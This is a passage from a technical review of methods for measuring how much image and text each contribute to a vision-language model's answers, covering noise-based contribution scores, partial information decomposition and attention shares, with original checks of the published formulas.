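Gat and colleagues developed the measure to stop networks from neglecting a modality during training. They added a penalty that grows as a modality's functional Fisher information shrinks. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour reveals the label in training, the penalty raised accuracy on grey digits from 41 to 96 per cent. It also raised the best accuracy from 52.1 to 54.6 per cent on VQA-CPv2 and from 64.8 to 68.5 per cent on SocialIQ. *Reducing Unimodal Bias in Multi-Modal Semantic Segmentation with Multi-Scale Functional Entropy Regularization* (2025) adapted the idea to models that label every pixel of a scene.

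Colored MNIST is also a rare case where the correct result of a contribution measure is known. A network that fails on grey digits must have relied on colour, and without the penalty, the functional Fisher information for shape was almost zero, as expected. But such an extreme imbalance is an easy test, and the networks were small classifiers.

### The algorithm for vision-language models

Huang and colleagues add the noise to the KV cache instead of the input. Their procedure has six steps:

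1. Run the model on the complete input, and keep its KV cache and its output probabilities *P*ₓ.
2. Choose a modality and add independent Gaussian noise to the keys and values at its positions.
3. Run the model with the noisy cache to get new output probabilities *P*_z.
4. Compute the cross-entropy *L* between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Compute the gradient of *L* with respect to the noisy cache, square its length and divide by *L*.
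6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until each modality has had three draws of noise, and average its results.

The average for a modality is its modality contribution score (MCS), written *C*. The ratio follows by division:

MCR(image) = *C*_image / (*C*_image + *C*_text)

If the image scores 4 and the text 6, the image's ratio is 0.40. The factor ½ from the bound cancels in the ratio, so the algorithm leaves it out.

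The ratio's meaning depends on which entries the gradient covers and what counts as text. The pseudocode writes the gradient for the whole noisy cache. Taken literally, this would make each modality's score include the model's sensitivity to the other. To separate the modalities, the gradient has to cover only the entries that received the noise, as the calculations below assume. Huang and colleagues count the question and instructions as text, so the text's score partly reflects how badly the model handles a garbled question. Noise in the text's entries also disturbs the visual information mixed into them.

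The noise has a standard deviation 0.1 times that of the cache for Qwen models and equal to it for LLaVA models. Relative to the cache, the noise variance for LLaVA is therefore 100 times that for Qwen, so scores from the two families are not on a common scale. The LLaVA noise is also a large disturbance, and *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related difficulty. Its method corrupts part of the input and then restores parts of the clean computation to find where the model stores information. Large Gaussian noise made the clean state so hard to recover that the experimenters replaced words in the question instead.

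On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged over 20 samples, an ordinary forward pass took 0.34 seconds. The measurement with three draws took 1.46 seconds and raised memory use by about 2 per cent, from 7,797 to 7,959 megabytes. With one draw it took 0.37 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the time for three. If one draw adds 0.03 seconds, three should add about 0.09, not 1.12. Token-level Shapley values can take far longer, at 25 minutes per example. But the four runs needed for the Shapley values of two whole modalities would take about 1.36 seconds at 0.34 seconds each, so gradients save no time over that simpler calculation. Huang and colleagues take the measurement only when preparing the steering method, not for each incoming request.

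The checks under the next four headings are original calculations from the published formulas, not findings by Huang and colleagues.

### The missing noise variance

The bound given above holds for noise of variance 1. For noise of variance *s*² it becomes

Ent(*f*) ≤ (*s*²/2) E[ ‖∇*f*‖² / *f* ]

Gat and colleagues include this factor in their 2022 paper, but the 2020 paper and Huang and colleagues leave it out. Without it, the formula is not always a valid upper bound. For example, when *f* = *e*ˣ and *s* = 2, the functional entropy is four times that bound.

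The factor *s*² also keeps the result independent of units. If a model stored its image keys and values as numbers twice as large but computed the same outputs, the gradient with respect to those numbers would be half as long, so without the factor the image's score would fall to a quarter. If the noise is set in proportion to the stored numbers, *s*² is four times as large, and multiplying by it restores the original score.

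When both modalities receive noise of the same size, the factor cancels in the ratio. But the algorithm allows a separate variance for each modality, and Huang and colleagues describe the noise as calibrated to each modality's typical activation scale. If the noise behind the scores of 4 for the image and 6 for the text had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the image and 0.1 in the text, the corrected scores would be 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 and 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. The image's ratio would then be 0.73 instead of 0.40, and the dominant modality would change from text to image. Comparing raw scores between inputs requires the same correction whenever the noise is set from each input's own cache. To apply it, the experimenter only needs to have recorded the noise scales.

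Even with the right variance, noise that is independent in every coordinate ignores the correlations in real data. Gat and colleagues (2022) scored individual pixels by functional Fisher information and compared the scores with those from SmoothGradSQ, an older method that averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the input. With independent noise, the two methods ranked the pixels almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.95). Using the covariance of the real data instead lowered the correlation to 0.13. The covariance version also did better in a test that masks the least important features first and measures how often the prediction stays the same. It scored 65.1 against 58.4 on images and 76.3 against 39.4 on sound.

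Huang and colleagues use independent noise, so their score is probably also close to an average squared gradient, and functional entropy adds little beyond a justification. Gat and colleagues also found that their method failed on a small text transformer, the type of network underlying vision-language models. Its scores for different words differed only in the fifth significant digit. This result is about single words, not whole modalities, but it is a reason to check that the ratio varies between inputs by more than its random error.

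### The order of the cross-entropy

Cross-entropy depends on the order of its two distributions. Huang and colleagues put the noisy output first in their equation but the original output first in their pseudocode, so the two give different losses under the definition above. The table compares these losses for an umbrella input with two possible answers, where the original output gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and "blue" 0.40.

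| "red" / "blue" after noise | loss, order in the equation | loss, order in the pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 (no change) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.632 | 0.696 |

When the steps run in the pseudocode's order, the loss is lowest when the noise changes nothing, so the gradient at zero noise is zero. For slight noise, the gradient grows in proportion to the noise, and the score grows in proportion to the square of the noise. Doubling the noise in one modality therefore quadruples that modality's score, even before applying the missing factor *s*².

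In the equation's order, the loss falls when noise makes the leading answer more probable and rises when noise makes it less probable. The gradient at zero noise is generally not zero, because it equals the gradient of the output's Shannon entropy, −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*). This entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all answers are equally probable, so the score measures a modality's effect on the model's confidence, not its effect on the answer. If "red" and "blue" both start at 0.50 and no other answer is possible, the loss is 0.693 whatever the noise does. Both scores are then zero and their ratio is undefined, even though a small disturbance is especially likely to change the answer on such an evenly balanced conflict input.

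The order affects the ratio even without a tie. Suppose the gap between the logits of "red" and "blue" is twice as sensitive to the image's cache entries as to the text's, and both receive the same slight noise. The equation's order then gives image and text scores in the ratio 4 to 1 and an image MCR of 0.80, while the pseudocode's order gives 16 to 1 and 0.94. The ratio is larger in the pseudocode's order because sensitivity determines both how far the noise shifts the output and how steep the loss is after that shift.

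The order also determines whether three draws are enough. In the equation's order, slight noise barely changes the gradient between draws. In the pseudocode's order, each draw's score depends on how well its random direction lines up with the gradient. With two possible answers, an MCR based on three draws falls below 0.30 or above 0.70 half the time, even if it would settle at 0.50 over many draws. More possible answers would reduce the spread. Huang and colleagues report that scores from independent runs correlate highly, but this doesn't rule out large errors on single inputs. If scores differ a hundredfold between inputs, the same inputs will score high in every run even when each score is off by half. A more direct test would be to repeat the measurement on one input and report the spread of its MCR.

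### Confidence

When the noise is zero, the two output distributions are identical, and the loss equals the Shannon entropy of the original output, whichever distribution comes first. The algorithm therefore divides by a number that depends on the model's confidence, and the gradient depends on confidence too. The table shows the effect for two possible answers, using the equation's order and negligible noise. The logit gap is twice as sensitive to the image as to the text in every row, and only the model's confidence differs between rows.

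| Probability of the leading answer | Shannon entropy | Image score | Text score | Image MCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.481 | 0.120 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.148 | 0.037 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.80 |

The image affects the logits equally in both rows, but its score is 20 times higher at a probability of 0.90 than at 0.999 because the softmax flattens out near certainty. *DEEPO* (2026), a training method meant to reduce invented content in multimodal models' answers, proves a related identity. If a model draws a token from its own output distribution, the expected squared gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 − Σ*p*². This is 0.48 for a 0.60/0.40 split and 0.002 for a 0.999/0.001 split. Raw scores therefore can't show that the model's output depends more on the image for one input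 than for another, unless the model is about equally confident on both.

The ratio avoids the problem in this table because confidence scales both scores by the same factor. In general, this factor cancels only partly. Larger noise makes the image's loss differ from the text's, and with more than two possible answers, the modalities may shift probability between different pairs of answers. The ratio also omits the total. Scores of 0.002 and 0.001 give the image an MCR of 0.67, as do scores of 2 and 1, although in the first case disturbing either modality has almost no effect. A reader therefore needs both scores as well as the ratio.

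A simple way to improve the loss is to subtract the original output's Shannon entropy. In the pseudocode's order, this leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the noise changes nothing. With two answers and slight noise, the score then no longer depends on the draw, and the image's MCR is 0.80 instead of 0.94. The raw scores would still fall as the model became more certain.

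### Token counts

The squared length of the gradient sums one term for each number in a modality's cache entries. If 1,024 visual tokens and a dozen text tokens all had the same gradient, the image's MCR would be 0.99 just because it has more tokens.

More tokens can also lower a score. Enlarging a photo from 448 to 896 pixels on each side raises its token count in Qwen2.5-VL from 256 to 1,024. If the larger version shows nothing new and the photo's influence is spread evenly over the tokens, each token's gradient falls to a quarter of its former size and its square to a sixteenth. With four times as many tokens, the squares add up to a quarter of the original score, so an MCR of 0.50 would fall to 0.20. This drop is correct for independent noise, whose effects average out over many similar tokens, but it doesn't mean the model depends less on the photo.

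*MoMoVL* (2026), a method for compressing vision-language models to run on phones and similar devices, uses a related per-sample measure. It takes the gradient of the training loss at each token, averages its absolute value over the token's dimensions, adds up the results for each modality and scales the two sums to add to 1. Because it doesn't square the gradients, dividing the same influence evenly among more tokens leaves the sum unchanged. But if each token's gradient stays the same, adding tokens to a modality still raises its share. *MoMoVL* also computes the shares separately for each layer and finds that the visual share declines after the early layers, which a single score for the whole cache can't show.

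Correcting for token counts may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) traces which training examples influenced a model's output. Image tokens made up about 78 per cent of the sequences in one dataset and 93 per cent in another, but rebalancing image and text had little effect because the two tended to activate many of the same directions inside the model. However, the paper measures the influence of training examples, not how much image and text contribute within an input, and no similar test has shown that the MCR can be left uncorrected. Until one does, it is safest to compare inputs with the same image resolution and similar text lengths.

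### Small disturbances and complete removal

A gradient describes what happens close to the actual input, whereas removal describes what happens far from it. The two can rank the modalities in opposite orders. Let an umbrella photo and its caption both indicate red, and let the lead of "red" over "blue", in logits, be

lead = 6 tanh(3*i*) + 2*t*

where *i* is the clarity of the photo and *t* the strength of the caption, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (as given). The function tanh rises steeply and then levels off, as evidence does once the colour is unmistakable. Removing the photo reduces the lead by 5.97 and removing the caption by 2, so by removal the photo accounts for 75 per cent. At the actual input, however, the lead changes at a rate of 0.18 with the photo's clarity and 2 with the caption's strength. Squaring these rates and dividing by their sum gives the photo less than 1 per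 cent. Neither result is a mistake. The photo supplies most of the evidence, and slightly degrading it makes almost no difference.

*Integrated gradients* connect the two approaches. The method starts from a baseline input that lacks the relevant information, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. For a token with embedding *x*ⱼ and baseline *x̃*ⱼ, the attribution is

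IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x̃*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̃* + *α*(*x* − *x̃*)) / ∂*x*ⱼ d*α*

The attributions add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. In the umbrella example, they are 5.97 for the photo and 2 for the caption. These match the values from removal because the path crosses the region where the photo's effect is steep.

In *GRAINS*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use integrated gradients to find the image and text tokens that most affect a model's preference for a desired response over an undesired one, and build steering vectors from those tokens. Their *f* is the log-probability of the desired response minus that of the undesired one, and they approximate the integral with five steps for LLaVA and Qwen models. They prefer integrated gradients to plain gradients because the latter can become very small when the model is confident, even for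 a token critical to the answer. On three text-only tasks with an 8-billion-parameter language model, steering reached an average accuracy of 59.8 per cent with tokens chosen by integrated gradients, 58.2 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, 55.4 with plain gradients and 52.8 with random tokens. The advantage over plain gradients fits their explanation, but the experiment tests how useful the chosen tokens are for steering, not whether the attributions are correct.

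Integrated gradients can also split contribution by modality. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) sums the absolute attributions of the image tokens and the text tokens separately, using a black image and padding tokens as the baseline. This method has two of the same weaknesses as Shapley shares. The result depends on the baseline, and absolute values hide whether a token raised or lowered the output.

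Another option is to use each approach where it is more reliable. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores individual tokens by tracing influence through the model's layers, but treats the scores as uncalibrated between image and text. It therefore masks each modality to compute exact Shapley values, then rescales the image tokens' scores so that the image and text totals match their Shapley shares. This preserves the ranking of tokens within each modality. A similar calibration could correct an MCR distorted by noise scale or token count, but the ratio would then reflect the effect of removing a modality rather than disturbing it slightly.

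Removal is also not a reliable standard for judging the gradient measures. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (2026) obscured the sound and picture of video clips and computed Shapley values from the changes in the logits of the words the models had written. For one of its three models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the median logit rose from 106.75 to 129.38 when both modalities were obscured. It is more likely that the obscured clips changed the model's behaviour in their own way than that sound and picture together had counted against words the model wrote while receiving them. Averaging over both orders of removal doesn't correct for this effect.

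## Separating shared, unique and combined information

When the image and the text are each enough to give the answer, they get the same Shapley values as when both are needed. *Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, distinguishes these cases by splitting the information that image and text give about the answer into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from each modality alone, information *unique* to the image or to the text is available only from that modality, and *synergistic* information appears only when the two are combined.

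### Four parts, three equations

The method starts from mutual information, which is the average of log₂ [*p*(answer | source) / *p*(answer)] over many inputs. It measures in bits how much a source reduces uncertainty about the answer, and one bit settles an evenly balanced yes/no question. With *R* for redundancy, *U* for the unique parts and *S* for synergy,

*I*(image, text; answer) = *R* + *U*_image + *U*_text + *S*

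*I*(image; answer) = *R* + *U*_image

*I*(text; answer) = *R* + *U*_text

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives

*R* − *S* = *I*(image; answer) + *I*(text; answer) − *I*(image, text; answer)

Suppose the image and the text are each a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the two bits always match and the answer repeats them, each source alone gives 1 bit of information about the answer and both together also give 1 bit, so *R* − *S* = 1. The parts are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the whole bit is redundant. If the two bits are instead independent and the answer is their exclusive or (1 when they differ, 0 when they match), either bit alone gives 0 bits, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both together give 1 bit, so the whole bit is synergistic.

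In most cases the split is undetermined, because there are three equations and four unknowns. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) settles it with a definition from Nils Bertschinger and colleagues (2014). The definition compares the real dataset with every hypothetical dataset that keeps the same relation between image and answer and between text and answer, but lets images and texts combine differently. Synergy is the information that image and text together give about the answer in the real dataset, minus the least they give in any of these datasets. A simpler rule sets *R* to the smaller of *I*(image; answer) and *I*(text; answer). The table gives *R*, *U*_image, *U*_text and *S*, in that order, under both definitions.

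| What the answer is | Bertschinger's definition | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| the bit that both sources share | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| exclusive or of two independent bits | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 only if two independent bits are both 1 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| two independent bits, both reported | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The definitions disagree when the answer reports both bits, as when a photo shows an umbrella's colour, a text gives its price, and the question asks for both. The two sources share no information, but the minimum rule still gives 1 bit of redundancy because it compares only how much information each source provides.

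### A value for a single input

All these quantities are averages over a dataset. The obvious starting point for a single input is the term being averaged, log₂ [*p*(answer | source) / *p*(answer)], which is negative when a source makes the answer less likely. In the original umbrella example, the probability of "red" was 0.95 with the photo alone, 0.01 with the caption alone and 0.60 with both. If the model's average probability for "red" over a set of umbrella questions is 0.25, the term is 1.93 bits for the photo, −4.64 bits for the caption and 1.26 bits for the two together.

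The three equations still hold, but they hardly restrict the result once parts can be negative. Synergy is 3.98 bits if redundancy is 0, but −0.66 bits if redundancy is −4.64. Whether this input counts as synergistic therefore depends on the definition of redundancy, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, build on a pointwise definition by Finn and Lizier (2018). Let *h*(image) = −log *p*(image), which measures how unusual the image is in the dataset, and let *h*(image | answer) measure how unusual it is among inputs with the same answer. With the same quantities for the text,

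*r* = min[*h*(image), *h*(text)] − min[*h*(image | answer), *h*(text | answer)]

and the other parts follow by subtraction. This formula gives the right result for the shared bit and for exclusive or, but it also finds 1 bit of redundancy in the colour-and-price case.

Ryan and colleagues estimate these terms by training entropy estimators on image and text embeddings, plus three small classifiers that predict the correct label, one from the image, one from the text and one from both. This requires a labelled dataset with a fixed set of answers. The scores describe what the classifiers can learn from the data, not how a vision-language model reached its answer.

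They tested the estimates on Hateful Memes, a set of memes for hate-speech detection, by adding a caption of each image to its text. A caption repeats what the image shows, so it should turn information unique to the image into redundancy. On the test set, captions from a 32-billion-parameter model raised average redundancy from 0.050 to 0.094 and lowered the part unique to the image from 0.173 to 0.127. But adding random letters also raised redundancy, to 0.065, so some of the measured redundancy does not come from shared content. On the validation set, random letters raised redundancy slightly more than captions from a 2-billion-parameter model did (0.0628 against 0.0620).

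Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, compute scores from the vision-language model's own answer probabilities. They run the model on the complete input, on the image alone and on the text alone. For each run they calculate

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *p̄*(*y*)]

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* in that run and *p̄*(*y*) its average over the dataset. A fourth term, *M*, comes from an estimator called BATCH, which trains two small networks to approximate the least informative dataset in Bertschinger's definition. The local scores are

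synergy = *D*(both) − *M*

text-unique = *M* − *D*(image)

image-unique = *M* − *D*(text)

redundancy = *D*(image) + *D*(text) − *M*

These scores can be negative, so Fang and colleagues set any below zero to zero before using them to rank inputs. *M* also depends on the other inputs in the batch, so they average each score over 50 random batches of 256. They call the scores ranking signals and say that a formal pointwise theory is an open problem.

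The text-unique score for a single input hardly depends on that input's own text, because Fang and colleagues compute *M* from the input's image and all the texts in the batch, and *D*(image) doesn't involve the text at all. Two questions about the same photo would therefore get almost the same score, even if one of them revealed the answer. Fixing the text and averaging over images is equally legitimate, and the synergy scores from the two versions have a rank correlation of 0.87. Adding synergy to the image-unique score avoids the problem because *M* cancels. The sum is *D*(both) − *D*(text), which takes two runs and a reference average.

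### Tasks and model families

Xiu and colleagues applied the dataset-level decomposition to 26 open models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. To run a model on one modality alone, they replaced the other modality's embeddings with noise of the same mean and spread. Synergy had the larger share on MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, and on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. Text-unique information was more prominent on Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, which uses medical images.

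Fang and colleagues found the same division with 20 models. They added MMStar, whose designers selected questions that require the image, and MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge. MMStar fell into the high-synergy group and MMMU into the text-heavy one. The table gives some of their results. Synergy and text-unique information are in bits, and the loss of accuracy without the image is in percentage points.

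| Model | MMBench: synergy / text-unique | Loss | MMMU: synergy / text-unique | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.10 / 0.63 | 11.2 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.22 / 0.75 | 12.7 | 0.32 / 0.82 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.88 / 0.42 | 11.7 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 1.8 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.62 / 0.82 | 5.1 | 0.10 / 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.15 / 1.78 | 0.9 | 0.02 / 1.90 | 0.3 |

Both papers conclude that the Qwen and InternVL families depend more on synergy and that Gemma3 and Cambrian depend more on text. A model's family affects this balance more than its size does. Gemma3, for example, depends more on text at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

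Xiu and colleagues checked the synergy figures by removing the image and measuring the loss of accuracy. Across models, the rank correlation between synergy and this loss was 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE, but only 0.46 on Reefknot and 0.40 on PMC-VQA. This confirms less than it seems to. From the equations above,

*S* + *U*_image = *I*(image, text; answer) − *I*(text; answer)

which is the information lost when the image is removed. Fang and colleagues found less than 0.03 bits of image-unique information for every model and benchmark. Synergy in these studies is therefore almost the same thing as leave-one-out for the image, measured in bits, and the check compares it with leave-one-out measured in accuracy. This would also explain why Xiu and colleagues got 1.112 bits of synergy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench with all three of their ways of summarising the embeddings. The embeddings only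 affect how the sum is divided, and one of its two terms is close to zero.

The image-unique part is so small because the question and the options count as text, and the model has no task without them. In Xiu and colleagues' example about a car and its window, all four models gave each option a probability of 0.25 when they received only the image. Nearly everything an image contributes must therefore appear as synergy, however important the image is.

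Fang and colleagues avoid this in a separate experiment on video and sound, where every run includes the question. The questions are about music videos and are meant to require both seeing and hearing. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 1.42 bits were unique to the video, 0.65 to the sound, and 0.32 were synergistic. Swapping videos between samples also lowered accuracy more than swapping soundtracks did. The same design with a photo and a caption as the two sources would suit conflict inputs much better than the existing image-and-text results do.

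Some of the published figures can't be right. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, but the four parts that Fang and colleagues report for POPE add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. The accuracies without the image are also surprisingly high. Gemma3-27B scores 82.5 per cent on POPE, where guessing would give about 50, and 55.8 per cent on MMStar, compared with 56.7 with the image. Either these questions are much easier to guess than their designers intended, or removing the image left some visual information behind. If it did, Gemma3 relies on text less than the table suggests.

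### Layers

Xiu and colleagues tracked these parts through a model's layers with the logit lens, which applies the last layer's output matrix to the activations of earlier layers. Synergy typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often dipped, and then rose sharply at the last layer. Text-unique information grew until the second-to-last layer and then dropped. Fang and colleagues saw a similar late shift toward synergy in LLaVA-1.5. When Xiu and colleagues repeated LLaVA-1.5's training, synergy and text-unique information both stayed low while only the connecting network was being trained, and rose once the language model was also trained, on visual instructions.

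*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reports almost the opposite for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On six types of question about photographs from the GQA dataset, language-unique information made up about 82 per cent of the total at the final layer. Vision-unique information and synergy made up about 6 per cent each, although the abstract puts synergy below 2 per cent. Vision-unique information was highest in the first layers, and language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19.

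The two results are compatible because the methods treat different things as sources of information. Xiu and colleagues use the image and the text as the model receives them. Wu and colleagues use the activations at the image positions and at the question positions, separately for each layer. By the late layers, the question positions have absorbed information from the image, and that information counts as language-unique. The 82 per cent therefore doesn't show that the image contributed little. Wu and colleagues likewise interpret their result as visual evidence being translated into language.

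Wu and colleagues tested this account on LLaVA-1.6-7B by blocking attention from the image to the question in all 32 layers. They predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for two of the six question types, but the total fell slightly for three others. For questions about spatial relations, language-unique information rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits, although the blocked path was supposed to supply it. They attribute this rise to compensation in later layers, but a fall would have been much stronger evidence for their account.

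The absolute values that Wu and colleagues report also look wrong. The average total of 22 bits is enough to single out one of about five million equally likely answers. Under the minimum rule, which they use, at least one unique part must be zero, yet they report unique parts of 14.18 and 2.01 bits for questions about choosing an attribute. They advise caution about absolute values and put more weight on the trends across layers.

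### A share made from the unique parts

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, turn the decomposition back into one share per modality:

*C*_image = *U*_image / (*U*_image + *U*_text)

The method sorts the embeddings of the image, the text and the output into clusters, then finds the four parts by repeatedly rescaling a table of cluster probabilities. This requires a dataset to cluster but no training. The share leaves out redundancy and synergy, so it is zero divided by zero in both the shared-bit and exclusive-or cases. On data close to either case, a little unique information determines the entire share.

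For LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, Amit and colleagues report a text share of 57.9 per cent. Putting Wu and colleagues' averages for the same model into the same formula gives 93 per cent. The question samples differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Strangely, adding noise to the images raised the image share from 42.6 to 44.9 per cent. Amit and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to the altered image, but they also say that their estimates are sensitive to noise in the embeddings, which could also explain the increase.

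In the conference version, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to six models and six benchmarks and attribute a persistent imbalance between modalities to low synergy. By contrast, Xiu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues find that synergy is the largest part for many models on MMBench. With disagreements this large, figures from different estimators shouldn't be compared, even when they have the same name and unit.

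### When the extra work pays off

For a single input, a simpler calculation provides most of what the decomposition adds to a share. If the output *v* is the log-probability of the answer, and *v*(neither) is the log of the answer's average probability over the dataset, then the interaction calculated from the removal runs is exactly synergy minus redundancy under any pointwise definition. This requires no extra networks. The interaction needs more careful interpretation when the image and text conflict. For the umbrella input, it is +3.98 bits even though the photo alone is enough, because the caption alone makes "red" so unlikely.

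The full decomposition is useful when redundancy and synergy occur together, because the interaction shows only the difference between them. For example, when the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1, there are 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy, but the interaction is 0.19. Knowing both amounts could help someone choose training data, which Fang and colleagues tried. They scored 3,000 MMBench examples and tripled the weight of 389 on which combining the modalities made the model much more certain but the synergy score was low. They halved the weight of the 746 examples with the highest text-unique scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then reached 64.3 per cent on MMStar, compared with 62.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0 when the weights depended only on how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty.

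The decomposition gained 1.3 points over a much simpler measure, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.4. On Gemma3-12B, the same procedure lowered the MMStar score from 56.2 to 54.3 per cent. A 1.3-point gain may justify the work when preparing a training set of multiple-choice questions, because the work can be spread over thousands of examples. The work is much harder to justify when choosing how strongly to steer one input, because the local scores depend on a reference dataset and computing the interaction takes only a few runs.

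## Reading contribution from attention and from internal interventions

A model computes attention weights whenever it answers, so the share of attention that falls on the image is the cheapest per-sample measure of all. Each layer has several attention heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, add up the weights from the token being written to all the image tokens, then average over heads and layers:

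image attention share = (1 / *LH*) Σ_layers Σ_heads Σ_image tokens *A*

Here *A* is a single attention weight, *L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads per layer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) treats nearly the same sum as a measure of how much visual information contributes to a model's reasoning.

### Why a large share can mean little

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, so a token's effect depends on both the weight and the vector. For example, an image token with a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.20.

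Some tokens attract attention without carrying content. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image tokens, mostly in the background, that receive high attention whatever word the model is processing. In a few dimensions, their activations have the same extreme values as those of the marker that opens the text, a known "attention sink" in language models. Masking these image tokens hardly affected performance, whereas masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the text's opening marker received about 30 per cent of the attention in an example from Gupta and colleagues, and blocking it did not reduce accuracy.

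*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) traces influence through all the layers because raw weights from single layers are unreliable. This doesn't remove the problem, as the paper finds that with a black image, under 10 per cent of the image tokens still collect over half of the relevance.

Token counts distort the image's share of attention, as they distort the MCR. With 256 image tokens and a dozen text tokens, evenly spread attention would give the image 96 per cent. Attention to the image can also lead a model away from what the image shows. In an example from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a model answers that a one-legged swan has two legs, and blocking its attention to the image tokens that suggest the usual answer shifts probability to "1".

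The most serious problem with reading contribution from attention is that image information moves into text positions. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examines pairs of images that lead a model to different safety verdicts. Blocking the final token's attention to every image token, in all layers at once, left at least 92 per cent of the difference between the verdicts. Blocking the path from the image to the text after it left only 24 to 56 per cent. The final token's attention share for the image could therefore be zero even when the image determines the verdict.

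The route image information takes to the output depends on the task and the model. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B names the main object in a photo, the information goes directly to the last few tokens of the prompt, bypassing the question. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) found that the proportion passing through the question ranged from almost none in Fuyu-8B to more than half in Gemma-3-12B.

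Even in early layers, attention can be a poor guide to contribution. *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (2025) measures attention only in the first layer, on the grounds that accurate tracking in deeper layers is infeasible. *MINT* (2025) finds that attention to the image is concentrated in the early layers and almost absent from the third layer on. But in the LLaVA models, Kim and colleagues found that early heads with high image attention contributed little, and the important heads were generally in the middle and later layers.

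### When attention does track use of the image

Attention is a better guide to which image tokens matter than to which heads matter. Kim and colleagues repeatedly blocked random sets of heads from attending to the image and fitted a linear model to estimate each head's effect on the answer. A head's importance had no significant correlation with its attention to the image. When they did the same with image tokens, the correlation was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that masking the image tokens with the most attention considerably degrades performance, while masking those with the least has little effect. The most-attended tokens probably include both sinks and informative patches, which would reconcile this finding with Kang and colleagues' result.

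None of this means that attention indicates whether an answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 across three models between correctness and how fragmented the attention on the image was. Yet masking the 30 per cent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

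Attention can also indicate when a model uses each part of its input. Gupta and colleagues gave models a photo of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked for both answers in one reply. They subtracted the average attention to each part of the input over all steps and samples. This removes constant effects such as attention sinks and token counts, but also removes the average balance between image and text, so the result shows only when attention to each part rises or falls. Attention to the image peaked as the models wrote the fruit's name.

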